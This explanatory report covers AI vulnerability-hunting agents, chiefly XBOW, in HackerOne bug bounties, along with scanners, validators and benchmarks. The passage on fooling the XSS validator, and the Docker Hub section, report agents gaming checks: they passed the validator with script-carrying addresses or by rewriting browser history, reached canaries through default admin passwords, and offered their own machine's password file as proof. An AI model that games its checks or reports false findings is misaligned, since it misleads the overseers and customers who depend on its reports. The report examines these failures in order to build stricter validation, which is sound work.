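# AI web vulnerability hunters in bug bounty programs and commercial scanners

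## Bug bounties, web scanners and how a report is judged

A bug bounty program is an organisation's standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws in its systems. Many organisations run theirs through a platform such as HackerOne, which hosts the programs, takes in the reports and ranks the hunters who send them. Since 2025, AI systems, which HackerOne calls hackbots, have joined the human hunters. One of them, XBOW, reached the top of a HackerOne leaderboard in mid-2025. The value of such a rank as evidence depends on how platforms judge reports, how they turn those judgments into a ranking, and what ordinary web scanners could already do.

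### Paid programs and disclosure programs

A bounty program pays for each valid flaw, and pays more for more severe ones. The program owner sets the scope, the list of systems that outsiders may test, and can open the program to everyone or only to invited hunters. A vulnerability disclosure program (VDP) accepts the same kind of report, usually without pay. Its rules specify where to send reports and protect finders from legal action. According to HackerOne's *Bug Bounty vs. VDP*, VDPs can cover more of an organisation's systems than bounty programs do, and they draw less attention because they pay no bounties. This makes them appealing for automated hunters, which have more systems to search and fewer competitors who may have found the same flaws first.

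Hunters have reasons other than pay to work on VDPs. In *The 2021 Hacker Report* (2021), 79% of those active on VDPs said they did it to learn, and 57% said they wanted to build their reputation on the platform. A good reputation can lead to money later. For example, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025), which offers federal agencies a shared VDP platform, makes researchers with a strong record there eligible for bug bounty programs.

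### From submission to closure

A hunter might find that an online shop's search page runs any script a visitor puts in the search term. The hunter submits a report that gives the steps to reproduce the flaw and the harm it could do. The report enters the state New and then goes through triage, a first assessment of whether the flaw is real, not already reported, in scope and serious. Program owners can triage reports themselves or pay HackerOne to do it.

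Where HackerOne does the triage, software checks the report before any person does. *How Hai Triage Works* says this AI check usually happens within 5 to 15 minutes of submission. The software may pass the report to HackerOne's validation analysts or leave it for a human intake analyst. When it has enough information and confidence, it can also ask the hunter for more details or close the report. If the hunter comments on an automatically closed report, it goes back to a person. In *Navigating the AI Wave*, HackerOne's head of operations, Lee (2026), put the share of reports that agents process at close to 50% in November 2026. He said that they match or beat human analysts on these simpler verdicts, but he gave no error rates.

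An analyst checks whether the flaw in the shop report is real. If the steps are unclear, the state changes to Needs More Info, and a report that stays there for more than 30 days closes automatically. If the flaw is real, the analyst writes a summary, suggests a severity on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale from 0 to 10, and proposes a payment from the program's reward table. The report then moves to Pending Program Review or to Triaged, depending on how the program works.

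The program owner makes the final decision on a report. GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, a handbook page for the software company's security staff, describes a typical routine. Staff recheck HackerOne's validation and decide whether the report is out of scope, informative, a duplicate or merely a description of a feature. If the report is valid, they calculate the severity, open a ticket for the fix and mark the report Triaged. In rare cases an owner reclassifies a report after that. Otherwise the developers repair the flaw, the hunter may retest it, and the report is closed as Resolved.

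HackerOne's *Report States* lists four other ways for a report to close, and HackerOne's *Reputation* attaches points to each.

| Outcome | Meaning | Reputation points |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The owner has fixed a real flaw | +7 |
| Duplicate | Someone reported the flaw earlier, or the owner already knew of it | +2, 0 or −5, depending on the fate of the original report and the timing |
| Informative | The information is valid but calls for no action, often because the system is out of scope or the owner accepts the risk | 0 |
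| Not applicable | The report contains no reproducible flaw and shows no security consequence | −5 |
| Spam | The report describes no legitimate vulnerability, or is incomprehensible or abusive | −10 |

A duplicate report often describes a real flaw that somebody else found first, and an informative report can be correct in every detail, but neither leads to a new fix. A hunter's validity rate therefore depends on whether these reports count as valid. If a hunter has 100 closed reports, of which 50 are resolved, 25 are duplicates of real flaws, 15 are informative and 10 are not applicable, its validity rate is 50% counting only resolved reports, 75% with duplicates included, and 90% with informative reports included as well.

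### What the leaderboard rewards

Every hunter on HackerOne starts with 100 reputation points, and the total can't fall below zero. HackerOne awards 7 points for a valid report at triage and takes them back if the report later closes as anything other than resolved, so a ranking on any given day includes some provisional points.

A bounty adds further points, depending on how it compares with the program's average payment. HackerOne gives 50 extra points for a bounty at least one standard deviation above the average and 25 for any other above-average bounty. A bounty at or below the average brings 15, or 10 if it is more than one standard deviation below. A program's first ten bounties each bring 10 because there is not yet enough history for the comparison. A valid report to a paid program can therefore earn between 17 and 57 points, while the same report to a VDP earns 7, or none if HackerOne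 classes the program as an Essential VDP. A modest bounty from a program that usually pays little can earn more reputation than a large one from a program that usually pays well.

Under these values, a hunter can gain reputation even when many reports are invalid. If a hunter's unpaid reports all end as either resolved or not applicable, the total grows as long as more than 5 in 12 are valid, about 42%. If each valid report also earns even the smallest bounty, the break-even point drops to about 23%. Informative reports don't change the total. However, HackerOne limits how many reports a hunter may submit when reputation drops, and programs can require a minimum accuracy.

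HackerOne's *Leaderboards* explains that the standard ranking uses total reputation over a chosen period. Viewers can filter it by paid programs or VDPs, and by individuals or collectives. The total rewards volume and a good choice of programs more than accuracy, since hunters collect points fastest where many flaws remain and few others have looked. Years ago, HackerOne acknowledged in *Expanding Reputation* that the score "occasionally obscured quality over quantity", and it introduced two averages to accompany the score.

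Signal is the average number of points per report, on a scale from −10 to 7, and leaves out duplicates and informative reports. Impact is the average number of points per bounty. HackerOne's *Signal & Impact* gives the example of two imaginary hunters, Alice and Bob, who both have 141 points of reputation. Alice's Signal is 4.6 and Bob's is 2.09, so Bob has reached the same total with a worse record of valid reports. HackerOne's *90-Day Leaderboard* describes a separate ranking for the last 90 days, which multiplies reputation by the hunter's percentile on both averages and excludes anyone whose Signal is negative. A hunter whose reports were 30% valid and paid and 70% not applicable would rise in the standard ranking but be ineligible for this one, so a claim about a leaderboard position is hard to interpret without knowing which leaderboard it refers to.

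### How a conventional scanner works

Automated web testing is much older than hackbots. Dynamic application security testing (DAST) checks a running web application from outside by sending it requests and reading the responses. The best-known commercial tool is PortSwigger's Burp Suite, whose *Burp Scanner* works in two phases. In the crawl, the scanner follows links, submits forms and logs in where necessary to build a map of the site. In the audit, it sends test requests to what it has found and examines the results.

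The audit works through insertion points, the places in a request where a test input can go. PortSwigger's *Audit settings* lists web address parameters, form fields, cookies, headers and the folder names in an address, among others. The scanner puts inputs from a stored collection of known attacks into each of these places in turn. The open-source scanner w4af, for example, sends the string a'b"c to every insertion point to look for SQL injection. Quotation marks delimit text in a database query, so if an application pastes the string straight into a query, the query breaks and the page may then show a database error. The last component is what *XSS Peeker* (2014) calls an oracle, a rule for deciding from the response whether the attack worked, for instance by looking for the injected text in the page.

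Scanners raise false alarms because a response that suggests a flaw can also have a harmless cause. In *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran a 2023 version of Burp against two deliberately insecure training applications, with 87 real flaws and 113 harmless cases. Burp found 70 of the flaws and wrongly flagged 21 of the harmless cases. Twelve of the false alarms were for SQL injection, where a harmless input containing a fragment of SQL can produce the same error text as a real attack. Another four were for script injection, where the page echoed the input but testing whether the script ran would have required a real browser.

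Other tests have no visible output to match. If the application never shows database errors, Burp can send an input that would make the database pause and then measure the delay. A slow server also causes delays, so Burp repeats such tests to rule out coincidence. Users can choose the number of repeats, and more repeats mean fewer false alarms but more missed flaws. Burp also rates each finding as Certain, Firm or Tentative, and PortSwigger's *Best practices for managing false positives* advises users to check anything below Certain by hand.

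Scanners also miss many vulnerabilities. According to *AWE* (2026), they miss many because they replay a stored collection of inputs and cannot create a new one when an application filters its input in an unusual way. They miss others because they never reach the page that contains them. Olsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2026), in *SpiderSapien*, built a crawler that interacts more fully with modern, highly interactive sites. It found script injection flaws in seven applications, while no other scanner in the comparison found them in more than two.

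### What a language model can add

A language model can read a page's text and work out what the page is for. *WebMaze* (2026), which presents a defence against scanners built on language models, gives the example of a scanner that recognises a login form, submits valid credentials and explores the functions available afterwards. A model can also adapt a test. If a filter removes script tags, the model can try an image tag with an error handler, check what survives, and adjust again. It can also interpret responses that match no stored pattern, such as an error message in the application's own wording.

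A model this flexible can still be an unreliable judge. Sun and colleagues gave their 200 cases to six commercial language models without a scanner. The models caught between 83 and 87 of the 87 flaws, more than Burp, but also flagged between 56 and 96 of the 113 harmless cases. Results were mixed when a model only checked Burp's findings, using fresh responses that software collected by resending each request. With the best instructions, one model removed 10 of the 21 false alarms but also rejected 16 of the 70 real flaws. The exact rates are uncertain because the test covered only two training applications and 21 false alarms. But the models flagged so many more harmless cases than Burp that a model's report of a flaw needs separate proof.

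### Which flaws leave a trace

How easily such proof can come from a machine depends on the class of flaw.

| Class | What goes wrong | What a test can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting (XSS) | An attacker's script runs in another user's browser on a trusted site | The script runs in a test browser |
| SQL injection | An attacker's input becomes part of a database query and can read or change data | Data, errors or delays that follow the input |
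| Server-side request forgery (SSRF) | The server sends a request to an address that the attacker chooses, often inside the organisation's network | A request reaches a machine that the tester controls |
| XML external entities (XXE) | The server opens outside files or addresses to which an attacker's XML document refers | The contents of a file, or a request to the tester's machine |
| Path traversal | A manipulated file path leads the application out of its permitted folder | The contents of a file from elsewhere on the server |
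| Open redirect | A link on a trusted site forwards visitors to an address that the attacker chooses | The redirect points to the tester's address |
| Cache poisoning | A shared store of web pages keeps a response that an attacker has altered and serves it to others | A second, clean request returns the altered page |
| Remote code execution (RCE) | An attacker runs commands or programs on the server | The output of a harmless command |
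| Broken access control | A user sees or does what only others should, for example by changing the record number in a request (IDOR) | A response arrives, but its meaning depends on who should have access |
| Business logic flaw | The design of a process allows abuse, such as a refund that a customer can claim twice | The process completes, which may be what the owner intended |

Attacks ranging from XSS to remote code execution (RCE) leave a trace that ordinary code can check. In *Hacking in the Age of AI*, HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins calls XSS, RCE, XXE and SSRF "deterministic" and says that hackbots consistently do well on them. He credits individual researchers with most of the high-impact, business-critical findings. HackerOne's *When Security Teams Can Prove Exposure Risk, They Can Reduce It Faster* describes a feature that automatically exploits reported flaws. It covers a similar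 range of flaws: exposed credentials and other sensitive information, XSS and other injection flaws.

Access control and business logic flaws are harder to prove because they depend on what the application is meant to do. A tester with two accounts can easily show that the first account can open a record belonging to the second. That is a serious breach if the record is an invoice, but intended behavior if it is a public profile. The server's response may look the same in both cases, so the tester has to infer the rule from the rest of the site or ask the owner.

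## How XBOW chooses targets and proves a bug is real

XBOW sells penetration tests in which AI agents attack a customer's applications, with permission, to find flaws. To see how well the agents worked on ordinary live websites, the company entered them in bug bounty programs on HackerOne. According to XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, software picked the websites most worth attacking, agents attacked them, and separate checks called validators then tested each possible flaw the agents found.

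### Choosing targets

HackerOne's programs cover hundreds of thousands of potential targets, more than a start-up could test, so XBOW ranked them by likely return. It first had to establish what each program allowed. Programs publish their scopes and policies partly as free text, so XBOW used language models to extract the permitted domains and rules, with some manual curation. This process produced some errors. One program that did not allow "automatic scanners" removed XBOW from its list of hunters.

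A scope often names a domain without listing every website under it. XBOW expanded each domain into its subdomains, so an entry for example.com could also lead to shop.example.com. It then scored every site on signals including its appearance, the technologies behind it, the number of reachable pages and functions, login forms, redirects, and protections such as web application firewalls, which block suspicious requests. XBOW has not published the weights, and some of these signals could either raise or lower a site's score. A firewall, for example, makes an attack harder but may also have stopped other hunters from finding the same flaws.

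Large organisations often run several copies of one site, such as a test version for each development team. Attacking every copy would waste effort, since a flaw in one probably exists in the others. XBOW grouped the copies by text with SimHash, which gives each page a short numerical fingerprint. Similar pages get similar fingerprints, whereas an ordinary hash changes completely when one letter changes. Software can therefore find near-copies by counting the digits that differ. XBOW also took a screenshot of each site and compared the images in much the same way. The agents could then concentrate on one site from each group.

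XBOW looked for promising sites and concentrated on particular classes of flaw, so its agents probably found more flaws per site than they would have on a random sample of the web. People also helped choose the targets and reviewed the findings before submission, so XBOW's description of its system as fully autonomous applies only to the attack itself.

### Many agents with narrow tasks

Ziegler (2026), in *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong*, describes how XBOW organises an attack. A coordinator runs throughout the test and gives tasks to thousands of short-lived agents, each with one narrow objective. One agent might look for script injection in a single search form. Each agent sends requests, reads the responses and decides what to try next, until it has a working exploit or runs out of attempts.

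The agents are short-lived because language models tend to build on their own mistakes. According to Ziegler's *AI for Pentesting* (2026), an agent that works for too long accumulates wrong assumptions and misread responses until it becomes ineffective. A new agent starts without them, so if one gets stuck on the fourth step of a 20-step attack, another can take over and may try a different route. The coordinator keeps a lasting record of the map of the site, the areas already tested and the leads worth following. Without that record, thousands of agents would keep testing the same areas.

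XBOW also splits a single search into steps that it can check one by one. To look for an IDOR, an agent first finds a working address on the site, and the system confirms that the address exists. The agent then finds a reference to a record and shows that it can open the record. Next, it looks for a record that it can't open when logged out. Checking each step catches mistakes before later steps depend on them.

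de Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, add that the agents use tools built for them, because browsers and Burp Suite are hard for a language model to operate. They also describe an agent that planned too much. Running on DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, it deliberated for many minutes before sending its first request, convinced itself that a flaw existed, and wrote an elaborate exploit script in which every address was wrong. Web testing rewards exploration, since little about a site is known in advance.

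Even a good agent will miss a flaw on one attempt and find it on the next. When de Moor and Ziegler compared two versions of their agent on live targets, a single run of the older version found only 23% of the vulnerabilities that the GPT-5 version found. XBOW therefore counts an area as covered only after at least four agents have examined it. If each agent had an independent 50% chance of finding a particular flaw, at least one of four would find it 94% of the time. The real gain is probably smaller, because agents running on the same model are likely to miss the same flaws.

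Agents that attack live systems can also damage them. According to its current documentation, XBOW has a separate AI model judge every command before it runs and uses fixed rules to block known destructive actions. It also tells agents to prove flaws harmlessly. If an SQL injection could let an attacker delete a table, for example, the agent shows only that it can make the database pause.

### Why an accurate test can be wrong most of the time

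All these attempts produce many claimed flaws, but most places on a website have no flaw, so even an accurate tool can report mostly false ones. Dolan-Gavitt, an AI researcher at XBOW, illustrated this with a medical test in his 2025 talk *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*. The test is right 99% of the time, for people with and without the disease, and 1 person in 10,000 has it. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

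The reason is easier to see with a million people. Of these, 100 have the disease, and the test detects 99 of them. The other 999,900 are healthy, but the test wrongly flags 1% of them, or 9,999 people. So 99 of the 10,098 positive results are correct. In general, if a share p of cases is real, and the test detects a share s of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then the share of positives that are correct is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

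Stricter tests change the result dramatically, as these figures for a million cases show:

| Real cases detected | False alarm rate | True positives | False positives | Share of positives that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 99% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 50% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50 | 1 | 98% |

The test in the last row misses half of all real cases, yet its positives are almost as reliable as those in the row above. When real cases are rare, reliability depends far more on the false alarm rate than on the detection rate. Language models working alone, such as those Sun and colleagues tested, raise far too many false alarms for their positives to be reliable.

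The 1 in 10,000 figure comes from the medical example, not from measurements of websites. A capable agent also filters its leads before making a claim, which raises the share of claims that are real. If that share were 1 in 10, about 92% of the claims that passed the original 99% test would be real. Repeated attempts increase the chance of a false report. A check that wrongly passes 1 bad claim in 1,000 would have about a 10% chance of passing at least one of 100 independent bad claims about the same sound application. XBOW made 100 attempts per class of flaw on each application in its test of software from Docker Hub, a public library of packaged applications, so its checks had to be stricter than that.

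A model can still report false bugs when it runs commands to confirm its own claims. Dolan-Gavitt showed a case in which an agent tried to prove it could read a server's password file. A misplaced quotation mark caused the command to run on the agent's own machine, and the agent presented that machine's password file as proof. XBOW's solution was to require a specified kind of evidence from the agent and check it with non-AI code.

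### What the validators check

The evidence a validator can require depends on how much the target's owner will cooperate, so Dolan-Gavitt sorted XBOW's validators by the level of cooperation they need.

| Cooperation from the target | Evidence | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Someone plants secrets by hand inside the application | The agent retrieves a secret from another user's data or an administrator's area | Targeted searches, including for access control flaws |
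| Software plants secrets automatically | The agent retrieves a secret from the server's disk, its database or an internal web server | Large-scale tests of open-source applications |
| None | A browser runs the script or follows the redirect, or a cache returns an altered page | Bug bounties |
| None, with less certain evidence | Signs of a file read, remote code execution, SQL injection or server-side request forgery | Bug bounties, with somewhat more false positives |

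The secrets in the first two rows are canaries, random strings too long to guess. A canary in a file outside the folders that the web server publishes can prove a file read or remote code execution, and one in a database table can prove SQL injection. For request forgery, the canary sits on a web server that only machines inside the target's network can reach. An agent that returns the string must have got past some barrier. According to XBOW's *Validate results with canary tokens*, the coordinator receives only the canary's location and a hash of its value, a fingerprint that can't practically be reversed, so the system can recognise the right answer without being able to leak it to the agents.

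A canary proves little if the agent can reach it by an ordinary route. In the Docker Hub test, XBOW had to change the applications' default passwords because many agents otherwise "solved" the task by logging in as the administrator. It also had to close network ports that the applications didn't need, since the models were good at exploiting the services behind them. For a similar reason, XBOW now warns customers not to put canaries in public fields.

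Outside hunters can't place files on a program owner's server, so bug bounty work depends mostly on the last two rows of the table. For XSS, the agent submits a web address and, if the flaw appears only after login, the saved state of a logged-in browser. The validator opens the address in a browser without a visible window and checks that a dialog box with an agreed message appears on the target's own site. For open redirects, the validator confirms that the first address belongs to the target and that the browser ends up on a domain XBOW specified.

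Confirming cache poisoning takes several requests. A web cache checks only certain parts of a request when deciding whether it can reuse a stored page. An attack exploits a part that the cache ignores but that still changes the server's response. If the attacker uses it to trigger an error, the cache may store the error page and serve it to everyone. XBOW's validator sends the normal request ten times and discards responses that vary on their own. It then changes the ignored part, checks that an error comes back, and sends the normal request again to see whether the cache returns the error. Each test adds a random value to the address to keep the poisoned copy away from real visitors.

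The remaining checks are heuristic, so they can find strong signs of a flaw but not prove it. For SQL injection, the agent must provide two requests, one that makes the database pause for one second and another that makes it pause for five. The validator replays both and measures the difference. Unlike Burp Suite's stored inputs, the agent's requests can take whatever form the application needs, such as an unusual encoding. XBOW's *Why LLMs Hallucinate Vulnerabilities* gives an example from Z-Push, an open-source server that synchronises email and calendars with phones. An agent suspected SQL injection from odd behaviour at login, but the system reported the flaw only after comparing timed requests with harmless ones and getting the same pattern repeatedly.

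### False positives against missed flaws

A stricter validator rejects more false claims, but it also rejects more real flaws that an agent can't demonstrate in the required way. Dolan-Gavitt illustrated this with arbitrary file reads, flaws that let an attacker open any file on a server. A lenient validator could require a single request that returns the server's list of user accounts, a file with a familiar format. This is easy to provide, but a page without the flaw could contain similar text. A strict validator could require a program that takes any file name and returns that file from the server. This is much harder to fake, but an agent might fail to write the program for a real flaw, especially one that exposes only some files or needs a different approach for each.

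XBOW's results for file reads show how much the underlying model matters too. In de Moor and Ziegler's tests, the older agent had a false positive rate of 18% in this class, while the GPT-5 agent had no false positives and almost twice as many findings. They don't give the number of findings, so a low error rate could have gone unnoticed.

XBOW has good reason to check its findings strictly before reporting them on HackerOne, which deducts points for invalid reports. If XBOW misses a flaw, it loses only the reward. A missed flaw is worse for a customer who pays for a penetration test, because an attacker may find it later.

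### How the model fooled the XSS validator

Dolan-Gavitt found that agents sometimes satisfied a validator without finding a flaw, because cheating is easier than discovering an unknown vulnerability. He gave three examples, all involving the XSS validator.

The first concerned the address that the agent submitted. Most web addresses tell a browser where to fetch a page, but one type contains script for the browser to run directly. XBOW had forgotten to check the type, so when an agent submitted an address of this kind, the browser displayed the expected message without any flaw in the target's website. The validator had confirmed that a script ran, but not that it came from a flaw in the target.

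In the second case, XBOW had switched off the same-origin policy in the validator's browser. This rule stops a page on one site from interfering with pages on another. Without it, the model was able to rewrite the browser's history, which can make a page appear to have a different address, so the check on the target's address was no longer reliable. An attack that works only with this protection off doesn't threaten ordinary users, so the test browser needs the same protections as their browsers.

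The third came from an attempt to miss fewer real flaws. Firewalls often block inputs that would open a dialog box, so XBOW also accepted the number 666 printed in the browser's console, a log that developers use to find errors. A console message is much weaker evidence than a dialog box. The evidence has to be something that the target would not produce without the flaw, and a site's own code writes to the console all the time and can print text from a visitor's request without running it as script.

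These three faults had simple causes, but de Moor and Ziegler reported a similar problem with GPT-5. It occasionally produced XSS cases that the validator wrongly passed, and they said the validator needed to catch up with "the model's creativity". Each new model probes the checks as well as the websites, so a validator that was reliable with one model may not be with the next. Dolan-Gavitt considers canaries fairly robust against this, since a model can't predict a random string, but most bug bounty work can't use them.

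### The claim of zero false positives

The abstract for Dolan-Gavitt's 2025 Black Hat talk, *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, promised validators that can "conclusively determine" whether a claimed exploit is real. But in his slides, he expected somewhat more false positives from the heuristic checks and listed two limits that better code would not remove. XBOW's *200 Zero-Days, Zero False Positives* (2025) claims zero false positives in its title but "near-zero" in its introduction. Ziegler went back to claiming zero in March 2026.

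The first limit is that the behaviour may be intended. Many web applications for home storage devices let their users read any file on the device. An agent that retrieves a canary from such an application has proved that it can read the file, but the owner wants the file to be readable. Bug bounty rules cause a related problem. A program's owner may exclude cache poisoning, for example, and close a technically correct report of it as informative.

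The second limit concerns IDOR and business logic flaws. Canaries can help if the owner plants them in private profiles or administrator areas, and XBOW found an access control bypass in the project management software Redmine this way. But Dolan-Gavitt's rule of thumb is that canaries work for breaches of confidentiality. They would not help prove that a customer can claim the same refund twice, for example, because that flaw exposes no secret.

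IDORs expose data, but to confirm one, someone has to know whom the data belongs to. In *Getting to “Should I?”, Instead of “Can I?”*, Muñoz (2026) recalls spending about an hour on one suspected case, searching public documents and asking around to learn what the application was supposed to allow. Language models often misjudge this. In the first study discussed in Semgrep's *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?*, 78% of the IDOR findings from an older version of Anthropic's Claude were false positives.

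XBOW's first validator for IDORs was a language model that listed arguments for and against each finding, then decided whether it was real. Muñoz writes that this worked better than expected, but the model didn't know how the application was meant to behave. XBOW then added agents that log in under different roles, such as manager or ordinary user, and record what each can normally see and do. The validator compares suspected flaws with these records. Muñoz reports significantly fewer false positives but gives no rates. The agents may still miss permitted actions that are rare, or record an existing flaw as normal.

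An agent can reduce the uncertainty by setting up its own victim. *Tales from the Trace* (Losada Pita, 2026) describes a test of Spree, open-source software for online shops. The agent created a shopping cart as a guest, attached a recognisable address to it, and retrieved the address through a second, unrelated cart. It knew who had entered the address and had good reason to think that other customers should not see it. Such a test is strong evidence when the data is plainly private. Spree's developers have since fixed the flaw.

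XBOW's *Vulnerability classification* lists 63 classes of weakness. Ordinary code validates 15 of them, including XSS, SQL injection and open redirects, and XBOW claims no false positives for these. AI agents validate another 39, including IDOR and business logic errors, for which XBOW says "some false positives are possible". The other nine are informational, so XBOW does not try to exploit them. XBOW states on its home page that code confirms the findings in every class on general release, but 35 of the 39 classes that AI agents validate are also on general release.

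The number of vulnerability classes is a poor guide to the number of findings. XBOW's *Attack types* lists the main attacks in a standard test as file inclusion, remote code execution, cache poisoning, open redirects, request forgery, XSS and SQL injection. Most of these have mechanical checks. IDOR testing is an optional extra for enterprise customers. So code may still confirm a large share of the findings a typical customer sees.

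Newer models are better than those of 2025 at judging whether a bug is real, but they still make mistakes. Ziegler's *Mythos for Offensive Security* (2026) found in tests that Anthropic's Mythos Preview rejected false positives better than many earlier models, but also rejected some real flaws when the evidence did not formally meet its criteria. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that security vendors got the best results from such models when experienced researchers checked the findings.

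XBOW's security team also reviewed every finding before submission to HackerOne, to comply with the platform's policy on automated tools. Ziegler calls this a compliance review and says that people took no part in finding or exploiting the flaws. The company has not said how many findings the reviewers held back, so its HackerOne results measure the agents, validators and reviewers together.

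## Tests on benchmarks and open-source applications

HackerOne's records can show how many of XBOW's reports were valid, but not how many flaws its agents missed. To count missed flaws, a tester needs applications whose flaws are already known. XBOW has built two sets of these applications and has also run its agents on open-source software whose flaws were unknown. Academic groups and other testers have run their own trials, mostly of other agents.

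### The 104 challenges of 2024

In 2024, XBOW paid several penetration testing firms to write small web applications with planted flaws. *XBOW validation benchmarks* (Waisman, 2024) reports that the firms received only a list of vulnerability classes to cover and designed the rest themselves. They produced 104 challenges. Each hides a flag, a secret string that an attacker can get only by exploiting the flaw, so nobody has to judge whether an attempt succeeded.

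*Mako* (Narisetty and Kore, 2026) counts 45 easy, 51 medium and 8 hard challenges in the benchmark. XSS appears in 23 of them, default passwords in 18, IDOR in 15 and business logic flaws in 7, and some challenges combine several classes. The benchmark can include access control flaws because its designers decided what should be secret and put the flag there.

XBOW then hired five human testers: one principal, one staff, two senior and one junior. They had 40 hours to solve as many challenges as they could, and XBOW's system attempted the same set without help. In results XBOW published in August 2024, the system and the principal tester, Federico Muttis, each solved 85%, or about 88 challenges. The staff tester solved 59%. All five people together solved 87.5%, or 91 challenges, so the other four added only about three to Muttis's total. XBOW's system scored highest on the easy and medium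 challenges and second to Muttis on the hard ones. There were only eight hard challenges, so each one changed a score in that category by 12.5 percentage points.

XBOW's system finished in 28 minutes, an average of 16 seconds per challenge. A person who used all 40 hours would have averaged 23 minutes. An agent can hardly explore an application and write an exploit in 16 seconds, so XBOW almost certainly ran many attempts at once. Its total time therefore depends largely on how many machines it used, and a firm could also cut the human time by hiring more people. The 40 hours were the time allowed, and XBOW did not publish how long Muttis took to reach his total. Cost or working time per solved challenge would have been a better comparison.

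The challenges also leave out much of a tester's usual work. A real website may have hundreds of pages and no serious flaw. In a challenge, the tester knows that a flaw exists, searches only a small application, and can stop after finding the flag. In March 2026, Ziegler described XBOW as having matched a "40-hour manual assessment" in 28 minutes, but the comparison consisted of 104 short exercises. It is good evidence that XBOW could exploit common flaws quickly in 2024, but weak evidence of how long it would need for one large application.

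### Where scores on the challenges stand now

XBOW released the challenges publicly in November 2024, and several systems now solve nearly all of them. The scores below come from Narisetty and Kore, *XBOW Analysis* (a page by the makers of pwnkit, a competing tool), and *Baselines Before Architecture* by Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026).

| System | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Mako | 104 of 104 | No source code, but its developers built or improved about 50 tools during the campaign |
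| BoxPwnr | 101 of 104 | Best results from about ten configurations combined; the best single model solved 81.7% |
| Shannon | 100 of 104 | With source code |
| Strix | 100 of 104 | No source code |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 96 of 104 in each of two runs | No source code; a general coding agent without security features |
| PentestGPT V2 | 85% with GPT-5.2, 91% with Claude Opus 4.5 | A specialised testing system |
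| XBOW in 2024 | About 88 of 104 | No source code |
| MAPTA | 80 of 104 | No source code; a specialised multi-agent system running on GPT-5 |

Mako built tools while working through the test, so its perfect score is less impressive than it looks, and it may do much worse on 104 new applications. When it failed a challenge, it worked out what was missing, wrote a new tool, tested it and tried again. The hard challenges then took a median of two steps, compared with about seven for the others, because suitable tools already existed. Narisetty and Kore conclude that tools, not reasoning, limit such systems.

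Dhakal and colleagues gave Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, only the address of each application. With GPT-5.5, it solved all 15 IDOR challenges in both runs and succeeded in 12 of 14 attempts at business logic flaws. The median attempt took 54 seconds, and the average cost was 67 cents. An ordinary programming tool can now reach a score that only a tester with 20 years' experience could match in 2024.

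Small differences in score between systems mean little, because the same agent can solve different challenges each time it runs. With the older GPT-5, Codex solved 70 challenges in each of two runs, but only 59 were the same, so the two runs together covered 81. A vendor that combines several attempts can therefore report a much higher score than one that counts a single attempt, even if both use the same agent.

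The test has also changed. pwnkit's *how to read an ai pentest benchmark leaderboard* (2026) reports that 39 of the 104 challenges no longer built on a clean machine in April 2026, because software they relied on had disappeared. Dhakal and colleagues had to repair about 40. Groups that repair or drop different challenges take different tests. For example, pwnkit reports scoring 93 of 95, or 98%, but its score would be 89% if the other nine challenges counted as failures.

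Models may also have seen the challenges in training. Waisman included a canary string and asked developers not to train on the set, and *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) notes that XBOW published no official solutions, to limit such leaks. Dhakal and colleagues planted a new random flag for every attempt, so a model could not succeed by recalling a flag, though it could still recall a method. XBOW had largely stopped relying on the set by July 2025, when Ziegler wrote in *Agents Built From Alloys* (2025) that XBOW's agent had become too good at the challenges.

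### The Docker Hub experiment

XBOW next looked for unknown flaws in open-source software. Docker Hub suited this because its packaged applications, called images, run with little preparation. Dolan-Gavitt started from about 25 million repositories and ranked them by how likely each was to hold a realistic web application. The ranking used simple measures, such as download count and date of last update. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also judged whether the contents looked like a web application, whether the project was mature, and whether the planned attacks made sense for it.

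The agents could read each image's files, including the application's source code, because they found more flaws that way. This made the experiment a white-box test, unlike most bug bounty work. Software planted canaries in each image, and agents then made 100 attempts at each of four goals:

- reading a protected file or running code on the server
- SQL injection, if the application used a database
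- XSS
- SSRF

XBOW made 400 attempts on an application with a database. With 100 independent attempts, even an agent that finds a particular flaw 3% of the time has a 95% chance of finding it at least once. The experiment therefore measured what XBOW could find over many attempts rather than how often a single attempt succeeds.

By August 2025, XBOW had reported 174 vulnerabilities to the software's maintainers. Of these, 22 had a CVE, an identifier in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Dolan-Gavitt listed another 154 as pending, although the two figures add up to 176. XBOW had yet to report about 650 other findings. Dolan-Gavitt said the hardest part to automate was finding maintainers and sending them the reports.

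His percentages by class correspond to these numbers of reports:

| Class | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected XSS | 80 | 46.0% |
| Path traversal | 18 | 10.3% |
| Open redirect | 16 | 9.2% |
| SSRF | 14 | 8.0% |
| XXE | 12 | 6.9% |
| Remote code execution | 11 | 6.3% |
| Stored XSS | 10 | 5.7% |
| Other file reads | 6 | 3.4% |
| Template injection | 2 | 1.1% |
| SQL injection | 1 | 0.6% |
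| Not specified | 4 | 2.3% |

In reflected XSS, the attacker's script is part of a request, so the victim usually has to open a prepared link. In stored XSS, the application saves the script and serves it to later visitors, which is often more dangerous. The two kinds make up 90 of the 174 reports, while remote code execution accounts for only 11.

XBOW's choice of goals shaped this mix. None of the four covered access control or business logic, so the table doesn't show how common those flaws are or how well the agents find them. Dolan-Gavitt also didn't give a clearly labelled number of images the agents attacked. The 174 reports could have come from a few hundred applications or many thousands, so the success rate is unknown.

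XBOW had to plant canaries by hand to look for business logic flaws. It tried this on Redmine, where different users are allowed to see different information. The agent found an authorization bypass, a way around the application's permission checks.

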